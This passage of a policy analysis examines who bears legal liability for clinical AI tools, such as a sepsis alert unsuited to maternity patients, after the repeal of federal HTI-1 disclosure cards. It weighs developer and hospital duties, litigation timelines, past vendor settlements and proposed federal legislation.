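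Developers have argued in court that their software only assists clinicians. HeartWise compared its program to an x-ray, which a doctor orders and interprets. Cerner pointed to the hospital's settings and training, the surgeon's entry and the nurses' missed checks. Developers have a good reason to take this position, since they cannot see how each customer sets up their product. *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, a guide from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that developers may also resist broad indemnity, especially when they use a customer's data to improve models for others. An opinion article on KevinMD (2026), a site for clinicians' writing, argues that companies lose doctors' trust when their terms put all the risk of the model's mistakes on the doctor's license. It recommends clear performance claims, a defined intended use and real indemnification.

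Lawyers who advise hospitals tend to assume that their clients face liability with or without a federal rule. Alaap Shah of Epstein Becker Green points out in PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can't Outsource AI Accountability* (2026) that laws on privacy, discrimination, contracts and professional duties already apply to AI. He said that "self-governance matters because defensibility matters". On this view, a hospital should record its evaluation of a tool because it may need to show that record to a court. A hospital could follow that advice by testing the tool properly, or by filing a signed form and never reviewing it.

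### Has a card moved liability in practice?

Courts have had little time to answer this question. Taylor's injury in April 2016 led to an appeals decision in November 2022, six years and seven months later, and Sampson's death in October 2015 led to one in May 2023, seven years and seven months later. At that pace, an injury from the month the cards became due would lead to an appeals decision in 2031 or 2032. All the decisions Mello and Guha studied came before the requirement took effect. A lack of appellate rulings about cards in 2026 is therefore almost no evidence of whether they shift liability.

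EisnerAmper, a consulting firm, describes two newer class actions against health systems over whether patients understood and agreed to let software record their conversations with doctors.

Past settlements show that official disclosures can also create liability for developers. According to MedStar Health, six health record vendors have settled with the federal government over alleged misconduct that may have left more than 70,000 clinicians using inferior products. One of them, eClinicalWorks, agreed in 2017 to pay $155 million after the Justice Department accused it of obtaining certification under false pretenses. HTI-1 required developers to attest that their software met its criteria, so a developer that falsely attested to having cards could have faced similar liability. The Texas settlement that California's attorney general cited likewise concerned a developer's claims about its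 product's accuracy.

The legal rules and these cases suggest that disclosure can shift some liability to hospitals. If a card lists a specific exclusion and a hospital ignores it, the hospital would probably bear more of the blame. The developer could still face claims over how it designed or advertised the tool or presented the warning. A vague card, or one full of "not available" entries, would shift much less liability.

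Disclosure can shift liability and still change decisions, because a hospital that fears a lawsuit has a reason to read its cards. In the example, the card adds $600,000 to the hospital's costs if the contract doesn't address liability. If the chance of such an injury and a successful suit is 1 in 500 a year, the expected cost is $1,200 a year. Turning the alert off on one ward might take an hour, so a hospital that knew of the exclusion and bore the cost itself would do it. Insurance weakens this incentive unless the insurer checks whether hospitals act on their cards or raises premiums for those that don't. Emergency departments' response to the droperidol warning suggests that hospitals might also drop useful tools to avoid the paperwork of justifying them.

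Developers have an incentive to list too many exclusions, because each one takes little effort to add and gives them another defense. A developer might warn against using an alert on surgical wards even if it works tolerably there. If every card excluded a dozen groups, hospitals would learn to ignore the lists and would be more likely to miss the entry on maternity patients.

### Responsibility after repeal

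Critics of the repeal reply that hospitals were already liable, because their duties to patients come from state law and the nondiscrimination rule binds them separately. Ending the cards, these critics argue, leaves hospitals with the same duties and less information. Craige makes a version of this argument in The Regulatory Review, writing that repeal moves the burden to the buyer, who must now investigate each algorithm. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to keep their own record of how often staff override a tool's alerts.

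The reply is right about the duties but overlooks the card's value as evidence of what a hospital knew. A hospital that is never told of the exclusion for maternity patients can more plausibly argue that it had no way to know about it. Repeal may therefore reduce some hospitals' legal exposure while making the injury more likely. The patient would have a weaker case against the hospital but a stronger failure-to-warn claim against the developer, provided she can show that the developer knew of the danger. She would also have to show that a warning would have made a difference. The developer could respond with ONC's own argument that hospitals did not use the cards.

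Cards that hospitals already hold will keep their legal force. A hospital that received the exclusion in 2025 will still have been warned in 2027, and it should save a copy in case an update removes the screen. A developer that deletes a known limit from its documentation after December 28 will have to explain to a jury why it stopped warning customers about a danger it had already put in writing. This gives developers a reason to keep publishing their existing cards, but that reason doesn't apply to tools released later, for which their lawyers may prefer a short disclaimer to a detailed list of weaknesses.

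Repeal also removes a possible argument for patients. The Fourth Circuit listed government safety standards, industry standards and reasonable consumer expectations as ways to establish what a developer owed. A patient can no longer cite HTI-1 as a current federal standard for new tools, though a court might not have accepted it as a safety standard anyway. She could still argue that two years of cards, and the voluntary ones health systems have adopted since, have created an industry standard or a reasonable expectation among hospitals.

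Congress could settle some of these questions. The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan bill from September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal law for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express promise about the product, according to the law firm Baker Donelson. A discussion draft from March 2026 would treat an organization that substantially modifies an AI system, or intentionally misuses it, as a developer for liability purposes. Under that draft, a hospital could be treated as a developer if it knew from a card that its alert did not suit maternity patients and ran it on the maternity ward anyway. The same might be true of a hospital that retrained the alert on its own patients, as Epic advised its customers to do with its sepsis model.
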